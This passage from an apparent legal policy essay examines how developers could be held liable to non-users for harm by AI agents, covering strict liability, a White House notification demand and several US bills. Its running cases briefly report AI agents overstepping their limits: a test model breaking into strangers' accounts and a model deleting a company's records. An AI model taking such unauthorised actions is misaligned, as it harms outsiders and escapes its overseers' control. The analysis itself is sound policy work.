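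According to Novaknown, the tip went into police records, so repair would have required Anthropic to help the police find it and mark it as false. These steps would have taken little work or money, and negligence law did not require them.

### The White House's demand

On 9 October 2026, the day Anthropic published its account, the White House's Super Intelligence Force responded by telling AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, remedy all harm, cooperate with law enforcement and introduce safeguards to prevent similar incidents. President Trump had set up the task force to deal with AI, which his administration calls "super intelligence". "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders wrote in the statement, which Curi and colleagues printed in full.

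The demand includes much of what a control-based duty would require, particularly notice and repair. But the Force did not ask for a complaint procedure, and it based the demand on national security and the government's responsibility to protect its own systems. It told Anthropic to provide "remediation services" to the affected organisations and "any harmed Americans". A foreigner whose data a model had copied would have to rely on the more general demand to remedy all harm.

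The Force's statement cited no statute and named no penalty. Nine days earlier, at a Senate hearing on rogue agents, Senator Ruben Gallego had raised the lack of mandatory reporting of rogue models, according to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The Force's statement did not create such a legal requirement. On 15 October, the Force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI, but it did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting, according to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, is to build a system through which AI companies would warn the government of breaches and hacks. Unless the system also requires companies to tell the victims, a small firm whose records an agent deleted could still receive no notice.

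### Strict liability

Strict liability determines who pays for harm without specifying what precautions a developer owed. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable, although he had not been careless himself, because he had brought onto his land something likely to do damage if it escaped. This is quite close to the control principle, since the person who keeps a dangerous thing is responsible to anyone it harms. A model that escapes a test environment fits this pattern well.

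The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) compares advanced AI development to blasting and storing explosives, which remain risky even with safeguards. It also argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. Economists of law often point out another advantage of strict liability. A company that must pay for every accident has a reason to consider whether to run a risky agent at all, whereas a duty of reasonable care gives it a reason to run the agent carefully.

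Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even if the employer was not at fault. That rule is hard to extend to AI agents because, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains, the employer is liable only if the employee has committed a tort. An agent with no legal duties cannot commit one, which is a reason to give agents duties of their own. A strict liability statute avoids the problem by making the developer directly liable.

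Strict liability would do nothing in case B, where there was no loss to pay for. Like negligence suits, it also gives a developer a financial reason to keep quiet. A duty to notify victims would counter that incentive, and strict liability would help victims whom a careful developer had harmed. The two complement each other, but Congress has mostly debated who pays.

### What the bills would do

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a draft released on 7 October 2026, is the federal proposal closest to a non-user's situation. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc notes that developers would have to pay even if they had taken reasonable care. The victim would not have to show any relationship of control, because the developer's responsibility would follow from the harm its system did.

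Broadly, a 2025 Rhode Island Senate bill, S 358, would have made developers strictly liable for injuries to "nonusers" when a model did something that would be a tort or a crime if a human did it, and the user had neither intended nor reasonably expected it. Ramakrishnan's proposal for negligence law is similar. The bill would not have covered someone like Adams if the danger came from the user's own decision to attack.

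The AI Agent Accountability Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would amend the main American hacking law. As 葉 describes it, a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases. In case A, Anthropic was testing its models' ability to hack, so it plainly knew they could, and the dispute would be about its precautions. The bill would not cover the other two cases, because neither a false tip nor a chatbot's encouragement is hacking.

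Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin proposed a broader law in September 2025. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, and defects that made it unreasonably dangerous. Liability for such defects would be strict, even if the victim had no contract with the developer. The bill covers financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress as well as physical injury, so it would close many of the gaps in negligence law. Victims could sue within four years of when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause, which would help people who learn late that an AI system was involved. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, the bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm.

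The bill's wording would still cause problems for some non-users. It defines a "person" to include companies, and its headings refer to harm to businesses, but the section on who may sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. The company whose records Claude Opus 4.7 deleted might therefore have to rely on the government to sue. Strict liability would also depend on the product's condition when the developer sold or distributed it. An internal research model, like the one in case A that broke into strangers' accounts, might never be sold or distributed. The test also fits hosted models poorly, because their developers can keep changing them after release. Europe's new directive handles this better by keeping manufacturers responsible for as long as they control the product.

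Control plays a larger part in the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill. The bill would make developers responsible on the ground that they have almost exclusive access to design choices, test results and control mechanisms. A court deciding whether a model was defective would consider whether people had a real ability to understand, direct and stop it in time to prevent the harm. Companies that run a developer's day-to-day work would count as developers themselves, much like the parent companies in *Vedanta* and *Okpabi*. Victims could sue wherever the state's product liability law allowed it. The bill would also apply if the developer regularly did business in the state, even if the harm happened elsewhere, so its wording could cover a victim abroad.

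This bill also weakens the incentive to give up control, because a lack of workable human control counts towards finding a system defective. Similarly, the institute's separate bill on catastrophic harm would keep a developer that publishes its weights strictly liable for five years after release for catastrophic harm it could reasonably have foreseen, no matter who was running the copies.

Catastrophic harm, however, requires at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, a billion dollars of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over any 12 months. None of the three cases comes near that threshold, and neither does the shooting at Tumbler Ridge.

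| Proposal | Who could bring a case | For what | What part control plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act draft | People harmed by AI, including third parties | Harm that AI agents cause | Little; reasonable care is no defence |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | US and state attorneys general; it also creates civil liability | Hacking by AI agents | Developers must take reasonable precautions against hacking |
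| AI LEAD Act | Attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals | Physical, financial, reputational and emotional harm | Looks mainly at the product when it left the developer's control |
| Product liability model bill | Anyone whom state product liability law allows to sue | Harm from a defective advanced model | Lack of workable human control counts towards a defect |
| Catastrophic harm model bill | Victims and the attorney general | Very large numbers of deaths or injuries, or very large damage | Liability lasts five years after the developer publishes the weights |

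None of these liability proposals would directly oblige a developer to tell a non-user what its agent had done. The closest provision in the institute's product liability bill lets a court consider whether a developer had channels for receiving reports of harm and investigated those reports promptly.

### The cost to innovation

Critics argue that wider duties would slow down useful technology. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) predicted that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. Supporters reply that lawsuits would push companies to build safer products. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office, says the AI LEAD Act would not stifle innovation, and the Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* argues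 that clear standards let innovation and responsibility work together.

Both sides mostly assert their conclusions, and the burden depends heavily on the duty. Telling the Philadelphia police about a false tip would not delay a developer's next model. Five years of strict liability for published weights would be a much heavier burden and might lead some companies to stop publishing them. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that these models strengthen defences and increase transparency. This is a serious argument against the five-year rule, but not against a duty to take care before release.

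### Watching users and policing them

A duty to protect strangers from users could lead developers to read far more of what users write. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and 100 of them are planning to kill someone. A detector that catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 90 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones. Staff would have to read the harmless users' private conversations too, and a company that feared lawsuits might report many of these users to the police.

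Users' privacy is a good reason not to require a general search of conversations, and the *Osman* standard does not require one. It is a much weaker reason not to monitor agents. In cases A and B, the logs recorded what Anthropic's own models had done in its own tests, so checking them invaded no customer's privacy. When an agent works for a user, the developer can often check the actions that reach outsiders without reading everything the user said. Keeping records is harder to reconcile with privacy. Six years of logs would help a victim prove what happened, but they could also contain things users said in confidence, so a law like the institute's would need to limit who could open them and why.

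Wider duties might also turn companies into private regulators. A developer would decide which users were dangerous, whose account to close and when to call the police, without the safeguards that bind a court. Ruggie similarly feared that governments would leave their own work to companies with influence. But developers already make these decisions, as OpenAI did when it set its threshold for contacting law enforcement and when it closed and then restored the account in *Jane Doe*.

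A statute could set the threshold publicly, require companies to give reasons, and let both the user and the endangered person appeal to somebody independent. That would reduce companies' discretion but not eliminate it, because a threat to someone's life may not leave time for an appeal. In an emergency, a company employee would still have to make the first decision, probably with incomplete information.
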